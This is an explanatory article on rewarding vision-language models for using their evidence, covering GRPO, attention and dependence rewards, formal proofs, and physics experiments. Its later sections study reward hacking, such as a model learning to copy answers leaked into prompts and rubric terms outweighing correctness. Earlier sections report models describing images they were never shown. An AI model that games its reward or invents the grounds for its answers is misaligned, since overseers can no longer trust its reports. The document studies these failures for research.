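# Training AI models with rewards for evidence use instead of correct answers

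## What it means to reward evidence use

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting its internal weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers who train language models to reason through problems mostly use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches a known correct one. Some researchers have begun to use an evidence-use reward instead, which depends on how the model uses its input, regardless of whether its answer is correct. Such a reward might rise when the model draws on the relevant part of an image, or when its answer changes after someone removes the passage that supports it.

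An outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful reading, and for many tasks nobody has a correct answer to compare with. An evidence-use reward that worked without checking the answer would help with both problems. Researchers are using formal arguments and a growing body of experiments to study whether such a reward can work, and whether the resulting model would be both capable and honest.

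A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. When given a photograph of a car and asked "How many wheels does this car have?", it can count the wheels in the picture, or it can recognise a car and give the number that cars usually have. Both methods give "four" for almost every photograph, so the answer alone does not show which one the model used.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) separated the routes by editing pictures to show, for instance, a car with six wheels or a giraffe with five heads. Each of its 554 edited images is paired with an unedited version. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the edited ones. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images but 49.5% on the edited ones, and 77% of their errors on the edited images were the usual count. Poor counting would have spread the errors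 over many numbers. Accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor guide to which models relied on the picture. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on those images, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right, against 64.6% for the smaller, freely downloadable Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy on altered images was even lower in an earlier test, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which added legs to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, among other changes. Five leading models of the time averaged 17%, and about 76% of their answers matched the usual one.

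A grounded answer comes from the relevant evidence in the input, not from prior expectations. If a model is asked how many wheels something has and recalls the usual number, it is using a shortcut, a way of reaching the rewarded result without doing the intended task.

### Outcome rewards and GRPO

Much of the work on evidence-use rewards builds on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO judges each response against the others that the model wrote for the same prompt. The model writes a group of responses, often eight, and each receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each response:

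Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, μ is the group's mean reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one. In the simplest form of outcome reward, rᵢ is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026).

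A response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If the model counts the wheels in one response and answers from habit in another, but says "four" in both, the two responses get the same reward and the same advantage. Training then strengthens the shortcut as much as the intended method. If all the responses in the group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

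Dividing by σ also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Two responses with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 get advantages of +1 and −1, just as they would with rewards of 1 and 0. According to the textbook, this gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses are correct or nearly all are wrong. The problem is worse for a continuous evidence score, because small and possibly meaningless differences in the score can produce full-strength updates.

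### Measuring whether a model used its evidence

To reward evidence use, researchers need a way to measure it. The measure that takes the least computation is based on attention. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents each one as a token. When the model generates a word, each of its many attention heads assigns a weight to every earlier token, which determines how much that token contributes to the next step of the computation. Researchers compute an attention reward from these weights. For a question about a car's wheels, for example, the reward could be the share of the weight that falls on the patches showing the wheels.

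The share of attention a model gives to the relevant parts of an image may matter. Alzahrani and colleagues found that, on their edited images, the counted parts received 35.2% more attention in one model and 19.6% more in another when the answer was correct than when it was incorrect. But when they amplified attention to those parts, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of twelve settings chosen for each model. Measuring attention can show where a model could have got information, but not how it used that information.

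Another measure hides the evidence and rescores the response. The researcher takes a response y that the model has already written and computes how probable the model finds it with the full image, and then again with the wheels masked out:

s = log P(y | full image, question) − log P(y | image with the region hidden, question)

Suppose a model gave "six" a probability of 0.6 with the wheels visible and 0.06 with them hidden. Then s is ln(0.6/0.06), or about 2.3. If it gave "four" a probability of 0.9 with the wheels visible and 0.85 with them hidden, s is about 0.06, and the wheels hardly affected the answer. A reward of this form is a dependence reward, and *Evidence-RL* (2026) is one training method built on it. The measure comes closer to cause and effect than attention does, because it involves changing the input and recording how the output changes. But it doesn't measure whether the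 answer is correct, since a model that miscounts the wheels can depend on them as strongly as one that counts them correctly.

The last of the internal measures is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a response to an image question relied on the image. To label the training data, they ran each question with and without its image. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response as not relying on the image. If, without the image, the model wrote that it could not tell, they labelled the response as relying on it. They then paired responses to slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising the topic.

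One set of probes read the residual stream, the running sum of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Linear probes on single responses reached 57% to 75% accuracy on these pairs, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the difference between the two members of a pair reached 71% to 97% on the same activations, so the activations do carry the information. The labels are the weak point, as Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge by calling them a behavioural proxy. A model that reads "four" off the photograph, but would also have guessed "four" without it, is labelled as not looking. The researchers used the probes for diagnosis and did not train a model against them.

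All of these measures concern what happens inside the model. Some rewards instead target what the model writes about its evidence. *SER* (2026), a method for questions about video, gives full format credit only when a response explicitly states what the model is attending to, and where and when it appears. These claims can then be checked, but according to the paper, the format credit does not measure how well they match the video.

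The evidence a model mentions can be very different from the evidence it uses. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked the leading models of late 2025 questions about images without providing the images. The models described the missing images in confident detail more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the textual cues that must have produced the answer, and instead described a picture that would support that answer. A reward for mentioning evidence would have reinforced these descriptions.

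### Four responses to one question

A small calculation shows the effect of each way of combining evidence and correctness. A model writes four responses about a photograph of an ordinary car with four wheels, and an evidence-use reward scores each response between 0 and 1.

- A attends to the wheels and answers "four". It is correct, with an evidence score of 0.8.
- B barely uses the wheels and answers "four" from habit. It is correct, with a score of 0.2.
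- C attends closely to the wheels, includes the spare on the back, and answers "five". It is wrong, with a score of 0.9.
- D attends to the background and answers "three". It is wrong, with a score of 0.1.

Under the evidence score alone, the mean is 0.5. The deviations from it are 0.3, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.4, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125, about 0.354. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the first row of the table. To calculate the standard deviation, we divide the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The other common convention divides by one less than the group size, which shrinks every figure in the table by the same factor.

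| How the reward is built | A: correct, 0.8 | B: correct, 0.2 | C: wrong, 0.9 | D: wrong, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 0.85 | −0.85 | 1.13 | −1.13 |
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correctness plus evidence | 1.31 | 0.33 | −0.16 | −1.47 |
| Correctness times evidence | 1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Correctness plus (correctness times evidence) | 1.35 | 0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

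Without the correctness check, the wrong answer C gains the most and the correct answer B loses. Evidence-only training could still work if, across many questions, responses that use the evidence better are also right more often, but the reward doesn't guarantee that.

With correctness alone, A and B are indistinguishable. This is the original problem with outcome rewards.

Adding the two scores ranks the responses sensibly, but the ranking depends on the weights. C would rank above B if evidence had more than about 1.4 times the weight of correctness. Researchers usually set the evidence weight well below that. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026), for example, gave its attention term a weight of 0.4 and each of the other terms a weight of 1. But on questions that the model always gets wrong, even an evidence reward with a small weight acts as if it were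 the only reward. In a group made up only of C and D, the whole difference in reward comes from the evidence score, and dividing by σ scales it up to +1 for C and −1 for D.

Gating removes this possibility by giving the evidence-use reward only when the answer is correct. The simplest way is to multiply the two scores. C and D then get zero reward, however carefully the model looked, but B falls slightly below average even though its answer is correct. *GRIT* (2026), a method for images that contain a lot of text, avoids this by keeping a separate reward for correctness and adding the gated attention reward to it, roughly as in the last row. Its stated reason for the gate is that a high attention score should not make up for a wrong answer. Neither gated version provides a training signal when a group has no correct answers.

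A researcher without an answer key can also replace the correctness check with a substitute. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trains models on mathematical problems using the format and length of the response instead of reference answers. Agreement among a model's own responses could also serve as a substitute. Any substitute introduces its own errors. For the six-wheeled car, most responses might well be "four", and a majority vote would then mark that habitual answer as correct and open the gate for it.

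### How the signal reaches the weights

In ordinary GRPO, attention rewards change the model's attention only as a side effect. The attention score is treated as a fixed number attached to a piece of text, and training makes that text more or less probable. The model can also raise the score by writing different text about a subject that already receives plenty of attention.

Berger and colleagues trained a model with a reward that compares its attention, in two chosen heads, with the image regions that its reasoning mentions. After training, the model wrote shorter reasoning that referred to larger regions. When they gave the same texts to the versions from before and after this training, attention to the mentioned regions had not increased in the two rewarded heads, though it had risen slightly across all the heads of that layer.

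A differentiable attention loss trains the model's attention directly, without needing to sample responses. "Differentiable" means that the training procedure can compute how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the loss, and adjust the weights accordingly. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) supplies a target map of where the model should attend, measures the divergence between the model's attention and that map, and adds it to the usual loss for predicting the next word.

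*Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) combines such a loss with GRPO. At each word where the model's reasoning states a visual fact, the loss pushes up the fraction p(G) / (p(G) + p(B)), where p(G) is attention on the relevant object and p(B) is attention on an equally large piece of background. A value of 0.5 means no preference. Over 50 training steps, the fraction in the chosen heads rose from 0.76 to 0.86. The outcome reward determines which responses to reinforce, and the attention loss adjusts where the chosen heads attend within them. The attention loss applies only to correct responses, so this too is a form of gating.

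Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, treated the attention distribution itself as the policy, the thing that reinforcement learning adjusts. For each token of a response, they take the attention weights in the model's final layer, average them over all heads, and rescale them into a probability distribution over everything that came before. To the ordinary loss on the text they add

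L = A × D(p, p_old)

where A is the GRPO advantage of the whole response, p_old is the attention distribution at the time the model wrote it, p is the current distribution, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training lowers L. When A is positive, this holds attention close to the pattern behind the successful response. When A is negative, it drives attention away from the pattern, in no particular direction.

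When the model has just written a response, p and p_old are identical, so the gradient of the divergence is zero. The term therefore has an effect only after other updates have changed the model, and for successful responses it mainly keeps p close to p_old.

On a seven-billion-parameter model, Reinforced Attention Learning beat plain GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the model scored 70.7 before training, 68.6 after training with plain GRPO, and 73.3 after training with Reinforced Attention Learning. A variant with no written reasoning still beat GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks.

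Li and colleagues apply a correctness signal in a new place, but they don't reward evidence use. The advantage comes from an exact match with the reference answer and a check of the response's format, including in the variant without reasoning. No term in the loss identifies a relevant region. Their results therefore provide no evidence on whether training can work without a correctness signal.

### Where an answer check can hide

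A method can also depend on correct answers through its region labels, even if its reward has no term for correctness. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) finds the important region of an image by repainting candidate regions one at a time and recording which change most reduces a model's confidence in the correct answer. An attention loss that uses these regions as labels never refers to the answer, but the answer was needed to produce them. The dependence is clearer in counting tasks, where a set of boxes with one around each wheel gives the number of wheels.

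A reward for evidence use can still depend on the correct answer. *CARE-3D* (2026), which trains models to request evidence about three-dimensional scenes, rewards a piece of evidence according to how much it raises the probability of the known correct answer. The model's own answer doesn't affect this reward, but the method can't be used without an answer key.

Correctness can also influence the reward more subtly, through the choice of attention heads. Berger and colleagues computed their attention reward for every head in the model and kept the two whose reward correlated best with accuracy. Wang and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they attend to marked objects, without using correctness. However, they limited the loss to correct responses and trained on questions that the starting model answered correctly in some attempts but not all. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language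 Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) uses a mask for physics diagrams that doesn't depend on answers, since it counts every pixel that is not nearly white as relevant.

The claim that a method trains without correct answers applies to its whole pipeline, including the labels, the heads and the selection of training questions.

### Capable and honest

"Capable" here means only accurate on held-out questions, which the model did not see in training. "Honest" means that the reasons a model states match the ones that actually produced its answer, and that the model admits when the evidence it needs is missing. Neither part of honesty requires a correct answer. For example, a model that replies "four, because cars usually have four wheels; I did not count" is being honest, even though its answer is ungrounded.

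A capable model is not necessarily an honest one. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of what the missing X-rays showed, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

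## What a reward on evidence use can and cannot determine in principle

*Evidence-RL* argues formally that outcome rewards aren't enough and that training needs some reward for evidence use, because a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. A similar argument shows that a reward for evidence use alone can't determine whether the answer is correct, because two models can use their evidence in exactly the same way while only one answers correctly.

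### What an answer reveals about grounding

Let X be the image, Q the question, Y the model's answer and S the reward. Let G equal 1 if the answer is grounded and 0 if it is not. When a judge computes S from the question and answer alone, S is independent of the image for any given question and answer. *Evidence-RL* concludes that

I(S; G | Y, Q) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning S reduces uncertainty about G for someone who already knows Y and Q. Strictly, independence from the image isn't enough, since grounding also depends on what happened inside the model. But a judge who gets only text has no access to that either. The paper calls this kind of training "evidence-closed", and points out that a more capable judge would not help.

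The paper's appendix gives a broader definition. A training step is evidence-closed if its signal is a function of B, which contains the image, the question, the answer, the reward and a further term F. The appendix then proves three propositions:

- An evidence-closed signal adds no information about G to what B already contains.
- Suppose two models produce the same joint distribution of images, questions, answers and rewards, but differ in grounding. Any training objective that averages a function of these four quantities has the same value for both models.
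- An audit signal A, such as the drop in an answer's probability when the evidence is hidden, reduces the remaining uncertainty about grounding. In symbols, H(G | B, A) < H(G | B), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

The proofs are short and valid, but they rely on an independence assumption, so the result holds for judges who read only text but not for every outcome reward. The assumption fails when the reward uses an answer key, because the correct answer depends on the image. If the question is how many wheels a car has, "four" earns a reward of 1 for an ordinary car and 0 for a car with six wheels. The reward therefore carries information about the image even when the question and answer are fixed. It can also carry information about grounding, because a model that earns the reward on both cars has probably counted the wheels.

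The proposition about two models covers answer keys as long as both models answer the training images in the same way. Whether they do depends on the training set. If 99% of the photographs show four-wheeled cars, a model that always answers "four" earns a higher average outcome reward (0.99) than a model that counts with 95% accuracy (0.95). If only half of the photographs show four-wheeled cars, the model that always answers "four" earns 0.5, while the model that counts still earns 0.95.

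Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested both situations with ordinary GRPO. They first trained models on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a blank grey canvas. When tested with the real diagrams, a three-billion-parameter model improved 52% as much as it did when trained with diagrams, and a seven-billion-parameter model improved 78% as much. Training with the real diagrams did not guarantee that a model got better at reading them. In two long runs with real diagrams, the smaller model's accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy on a separate test of locating named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

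They then built plots of labelled points and asked, for instance, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Many plots had a twin in which that point was moved sideways, changing the answer from, say, −1 to 6. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both twins, so it can't get both right. Before training, the model answered only 0.3% of questions correctly without the images. After 100 training steps with rewards for correctness and format alone, accuracy on plots more crowded than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Thirty steps of training on grey canvases produced almost none of the gain that 30 steps on real images did. When the researchers added captions that revealed the answers to the training questions, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds. An outcome reward can therefore teach a model to use its evidence, provided that guessing without the evidence earns almost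 no reward.

The broader definition in *Evidence-RL* has a different weakness. B contains the image, so a judge who compares the answer with the picture also counts as evidence-closed. The audit's advantage therefore can't come from access to the image. The argument depends on F, which the paper never defines. If F includes the model's current weights, anyone who knows B can calculate how the answer's probability would change with the wheels hidden, and the audit adds nothing. The audit helps only if B leaves the weights out. It then provides information about how the model would respond to an input it did not receive.

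The third proposition assumes that the audit is informative and does not prove it. Its condition, that I(A; G | B) is greater than zero, is the same inequality in different notation.

### Swapping the answers

Measures of evidence use have a matching limit. The derivation below is our own and does not come from a published paper.

Consider answers that consist of a single token. Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y with the wheels visible, and P₀(y) the probability with the wheels hidden. The dependence reward for y is log P(y) − log P₀(y). Its average over the answers that the model gives with the wheels visible is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

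D(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / P₀(y)]

Now relabel the answers. Wherever the original model would answer "four", the new model answers "five"; "five" becomes "six", and "six" becomes "four". The relabelling is the same for every image, whether or not the wheels are visible. For a photograph of a six-wheeled car, the probabilities might be:

| Answer | Original, wheels visible | Original, wheels hidden | Relabelled, wheels visible | Relabelled, wheels hidden |
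|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| five | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| six | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The divergence for the original model is 0.30 ln(0.30/0.90) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.04) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.06), or about 1.14. The relabelled model's divergence is the same, because it is the sum of the same three terms in a different order. But the most probable answer has changed from "six", which is correct, to "four". The relabelled model also answers "five" for ordinary cars and "six" for cars with five wheels, so its most probable answer is always wrong if the original model's was always right.

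Attention rewards and probes don't detect the difference either. An engineer could build the relabelled model just by reordering the answer words in the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into word probabilities. This would leave all the attention weights, and all the activations a probe might read, unchanged. Comparing the wheels with control regions, as *Evidence-RL* does, wouldn't help, because the relabelling doesn't change those probability drops either.

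The restriction to single tokens matters because, when a model reasons in writing, its earlier tokens become input for later ones, so relabelling the numbers in its reasoning would change its later attention. The argument extends to longer responses if the relabelling affects only the final answer token.

This argument applies to any reward that treats all labels the same. Treating them differently helps only if the reward has information about which label is right, though a little may be enough. For example, if a model's only fault were a fixed relabelling of ten answers, nine examples with different correct answers would reveal the whole permutation.

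The table also indicates that training would strengthen whichever link between evidence and answer each model already had. With the wheels visible, the original model's highest dependence reward is for "six" and the relabelled model's is for "four", and the two rewards are equally large.

### Shaping rewards with no task underneath

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress, to tasks whose main reward comes late or rarely. A badly chosen shaping reward can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting the shaping reward.

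Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that preserves the best policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. Over an episode of N steps, each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum, which leaves only the two ends:

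total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has zero potential, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this total is the same for every policy. Adding it to the task reward can't change which policy is best.

If there is no task reward, every policy receives a total of −Φ(s₀), so every policy is optimal, including one that answers at random. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is the number of wheels a model has inspected, returning to zero when it answers. A model that inspects four wheels receives +1 four times and then −4, for a total of zero, which is also the total for a model that answers immediately. Under GRPO, all the responses to a question would receive the same total, so training would have no effect.

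A nonzero final potential creates a preference, but that preference may be unrelated to the task. In an example from Grześ, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, they are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent chooses the second whenever γ is above 10/99.

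A shaping reward that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy for any task therefore can't identify that policy. The evidence-use rewards in current experiments favour some responses over others, because they score a finished response and never subtract that score later, so they fall outside the guarantee even when combined with an answer check. Ng and colleagues proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same limit in a review of newer methods. The guarantees apply when the shaping term is added to a task reward, so a reward that replaces the task reward needs its own proof of a connection to the task.

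### A formal definition of reward hacking

When an evidence-use reward replaces the answer check, it serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a proxy can go wrong. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) its average total under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

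J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. One of their examples is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward.

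Few proxies meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set includes all policies that can choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if the set includes only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Potential-based shaping with no task reward is unhackable only because it gives every policy the same value.

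The theorem covers rewards that depend on states and actions. Attention and dependence rewards also depend on the model's internal workings, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The definition of a hackable pair still applies, and the wheel question provides an example. With the wheels hidden in a photograph of an ordinary car, a model might answer "four" with probability 0.85 and "five" with probability 0.02. Always answering "four" when the wheels are visible would then earn a dependence reward of ln(1/0.85), or 0.16, with 100% accuracy, while always answering "five" would earn ln(1/0.02), or 3.9, with zero accuracy. The dependence reward is higher for answers the model gives low probability when the evidence is hidden, and in ordinary photographs the correct answer is usually a likely one.

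Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, since training may never reach the bad policies. They conclude that preventing hacking in practice means restricting the available policies or limiting how hard training optimises the proxy reward.

### When evidence use could stand in for correctness

An evidence-use reward might be enough on its own if the model already reaches the right answer when it uses the evidence, the rewarded evidence is necessary and sufficient for that answer, and training changes the model only slightly.

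The need for existing skill follows from simple accounting. Let u be the share of responses that use the evidence, a₁ the accuracy of those responses, and a₀ the accuracy of the rest. Then

accuracy = u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀

Let u be the probability that a model uses the evidence, a₁ its accuracy when it does, and a₀ its accuracy when it doesn't. With a₁ at 0.9 and a₀ at 0.5, raising u from 0.4 to 0.8 raises overall accuracy from 0.66 to 0.82. With a₁ at 0.3, the same change lowers it from 0.42 to 0.34. An evidence-use reward acts on u and does not directly improve a₁. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, a low a₁ was sometimes the problem. Where the starting model could not identify which point a question referred to, it gave the right coordinate only 14.3% of the time. Training on correct answers with real images raised this to 62.9%, but a reward for looking at the plot would not have provided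 information about which point was right.

Evidence is necessary if the model can't get the answer without it, and sufficient if it settles the answer. Ordinary photographs often don't contain sufficient evidence. For example, a side view of a car shows only two wheels, so a model asked how many wheels the car has needs general knowledge to answer "four". The regions that *Evidence-RL* rewards are boxes around whole objects, and the paper acknowledges that these may not contain what a particular question requires.

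Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, shows what can happen when the evidence isn't necessary. Xu trained a model to answer questions about videos and penalized correct answers that stayed the same after the frames were shuffled. With no penalty, 91% of the trained model's answers stayed the same after shuffling, and its accuracy was 82%. With the strongest penalty, 48% stayed the same and accuracy was 55%. The model trained with the strongest penalty therefore depended more on frame order but was less accurate. This matches the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' definition, and it appeared even though the reward still included correctness.

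Xu interprets this as evidence that the shortcut had inflated accuracy. The share of answers that were both correct and changed by shuffling rose from about 4% to 17%, which gives this view some support. But the reward formula suggests another cause. Even at half the strongest penalty, a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling gets a reward of 0, while a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. Many questions about a video need only one frame, and for those the penalty gave a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

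Staying near the starting model matters because evidence use and accuracy may be correlated there but not after further training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines reward hacking in these terms. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. In typical human driving, for example, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes, but a policy that maximises speed can do worse than a typical driver. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The *Correlated Proxies* definition allows a proxy to rank some policies wrongly, as long as optimising it does not lower the true reward below that of the starting policy.

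Developers often limit how much training changes a model by penalising its KL divergence from the starting model. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses is at most δ, accuracy can't change by more than √(δ/2). A δ of 0.02 therefore limits both gains and losses in accuracy to 10 percentage points.

When the divergence is large, it doesn't show whether the model changed for the better. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained one model on math problems whose prompts contained the answer, disguised as a problem number, and another on the same problems without the answer. Only the first model learned to copy the answer, but the KL term rose similarly in both.

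## Vision experiments that drop or weaken the answer check

To find out whether an attention reward can replace an outcome reward, researchers need four versions of the same model: one trained with neither reward, one with only the attention reward, one with only the outcome reward, and one with both. Most studies of attention rewards include only the versions that keep the outcome reward. Lilienthal and colleagues trained all four on physics problems.

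### Physics problems with and without an answer reward

The experiment used two freely downloadable vision-language models, Gemma 4 E2B from Google and Molmo2-O 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and PhyX, a benchmark of 3,000 physics questions with images. The researchers trained each model with GRPO on about 2,000 of the questions, with eight responses per question, and tested it on the rest.

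Each response had to contain four labelled parts: the reasoning, the answer, its unit and the physical principle. A format reward gave a quarter of a point for each part that was present, regardless of its content. Every trained version received this reward, so the version with "neither" reward still learned to produce the format. For the accuracy reward, three copies of the language model GPT-oss 120B compared the answer with a reference answer and could give partial credit. A different model, Claude Haiku 5.5, graded the final test, so a response could not score well just by exploiting quirks of the training judge.

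The attention reward needs no labels. For each token that the model generates, the researchers take the attention weights in the final layer, average them over all heads, and keep the weights on the image patches. They rescale these so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. A mask F marks every pixel that is not nearly white as foreground. With  for the rescaled attention, the score is

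r = Σ Âᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ / Σ Fᵢⱼ

averaged over the whole response. The paper calls this "the fraction of attention mass on non-white foreground pixels", but a fraction of the attention would have the total attention in the denominator. This formula has the foreground's area there, so it gives the average rescaled attention of a foreground pixel.

Suppose an image has four patches, two of them foreground, and the model gives attention weights of 0.3 to each foreground patch and 0.3 and 0.1 to the background patches. After rescaling, the weights are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the reward is 1, the maximum, although 40% of the attention is on the background. If the model instead puts all its attention on one foreground patch, the reward is only 0.5. The formula therefore favours even coverage of the foreground over avoiding the background. The rescaling also discards the total attention on the image, so a model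 that mostly ignores the image can score as well as one that relies on it.

The table shows accuracy on the PhyX test problems, where 0.047 means 4.7%. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across three runs.

| Rewards used in training | Gemma 4 E2B | Molmo2-O 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.047 ± 0.002 | 0.057 ± 0.005 |
| Format | 0.071 ± 0.041 | 0.045 ± 0.007 |
| Format and attention | 0.053 ± 0.044 | 0.045 ± 0.012 |
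| Format and accuracy | 0.183 ± 0.033 | 0.085 ± 0.021 |
| Format, accuracy and attention | 0.171 ± 0.012 | 0.097 ± 0.013 |

Without the accuracy reward, adding the attention reward did not help either model. Adding the accuracy reward to the format reward raised accuracy by 0.112 on Gemma and 0.040 on Molmo, both more than three times their standard errors. The attention result is more certain for Molmo, where the standard error of the difference is about 0.008, so a gain of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely. For Gemma, the standard error is about 0.035, so a gain of several points is still possible. Two further physics tests, which the models had not trained for, also showed no sign of a benefit. Pooled over all three tests, adding the attention reward to the format reward changed accuracy from 0.101 to 0.080 on Gemma and from 0.061 to 0.062 on Molmo.

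Lilienthal and colleagues call the attention reward a useful complement to the accuracy reward because combining the two gave Molmo its best score. But that gain of 0.012 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.014, and Gemma's accuracy fell by 0.012. The averages may also leave out weaker runs. The main text reports three runs per version, but the appendix calls them the "top-3 runs", and one analysis uses six Molmo runs with a single type of reward.

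The untrained models are a poor baseline. They were prompted to give only the final answer, while the trained models wrote out their reasoning first, so some of the difference between them could come from the prompt. The comparisons between trained versions don't have this problem.

Attention alone probably failed partly because the models could rarely solve these problems in the first place, so looking at the diagram more often would seldom have led to a right answer. The mask is also crude because it covers everything drawn on the page, including labels and arrows that may be irrelevant to the question.

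The attention reward narrowed Molmo's attention over the image. The researchers measured the spread of attention on a scale from 0 for a single patch to 1 for a uniform spread. It was 0.773 in the best Molmo run with the accuracy reward alone and 0.683 in the best run with both rewards. Accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose from 0.108 to 0.135. Training Gemma with format and accuracy rewards narrowed the spread from 0.615 to 0.514. Adding the attention reward narrowed it much less, to 0.499, and accuracy on spatial relations fell from 0.196 to 0.173.

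Another version of the experiment weakened the answer check by using a rubric reward that gave correctness a weight of 0.50 and divided the rest among the principle, unit, reasoning and format. Few responses were correct, so correctness alone would have distinguished between responses in only 28% of Molmo's groups and 39% of Gemma's. With the whole rubric, these figures were 89% and 95%, so the other terms often determined what the models learned.

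The models then improved on the easier parts of the rubric. Among Gemma's well-formatted responses, the score for units rose from 0.77 to 0.88 during training, while the score for correctness fell from 0.26 to 0.14. On Molmo, the scores for principles and units rose, while correctness stayed near 0.06. Gemma's final test accuracy was 0.178 with the rubric, close to the 0.183 it reached with the simpler accuracy reward. Molmo's was 0.049 with the rubric and 0.085 with the accuracy reward. Although the rubric does not measure evidence use, an attention reward can come to dominate training in the same way.

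### Noise in the attention map and random regions

Lilienthal and colleagues ran two controls on Molmo to test what the attention reward contributed. Both kept the accuracy reward. In the noise control, they added random numbers to the rescaled attention map before computing the reward, with new numbers for each response. Pooled accuracy on the three tests was 0.115 with the real map. It fell to 0.066, 0.055 and 0.048 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, respectively.

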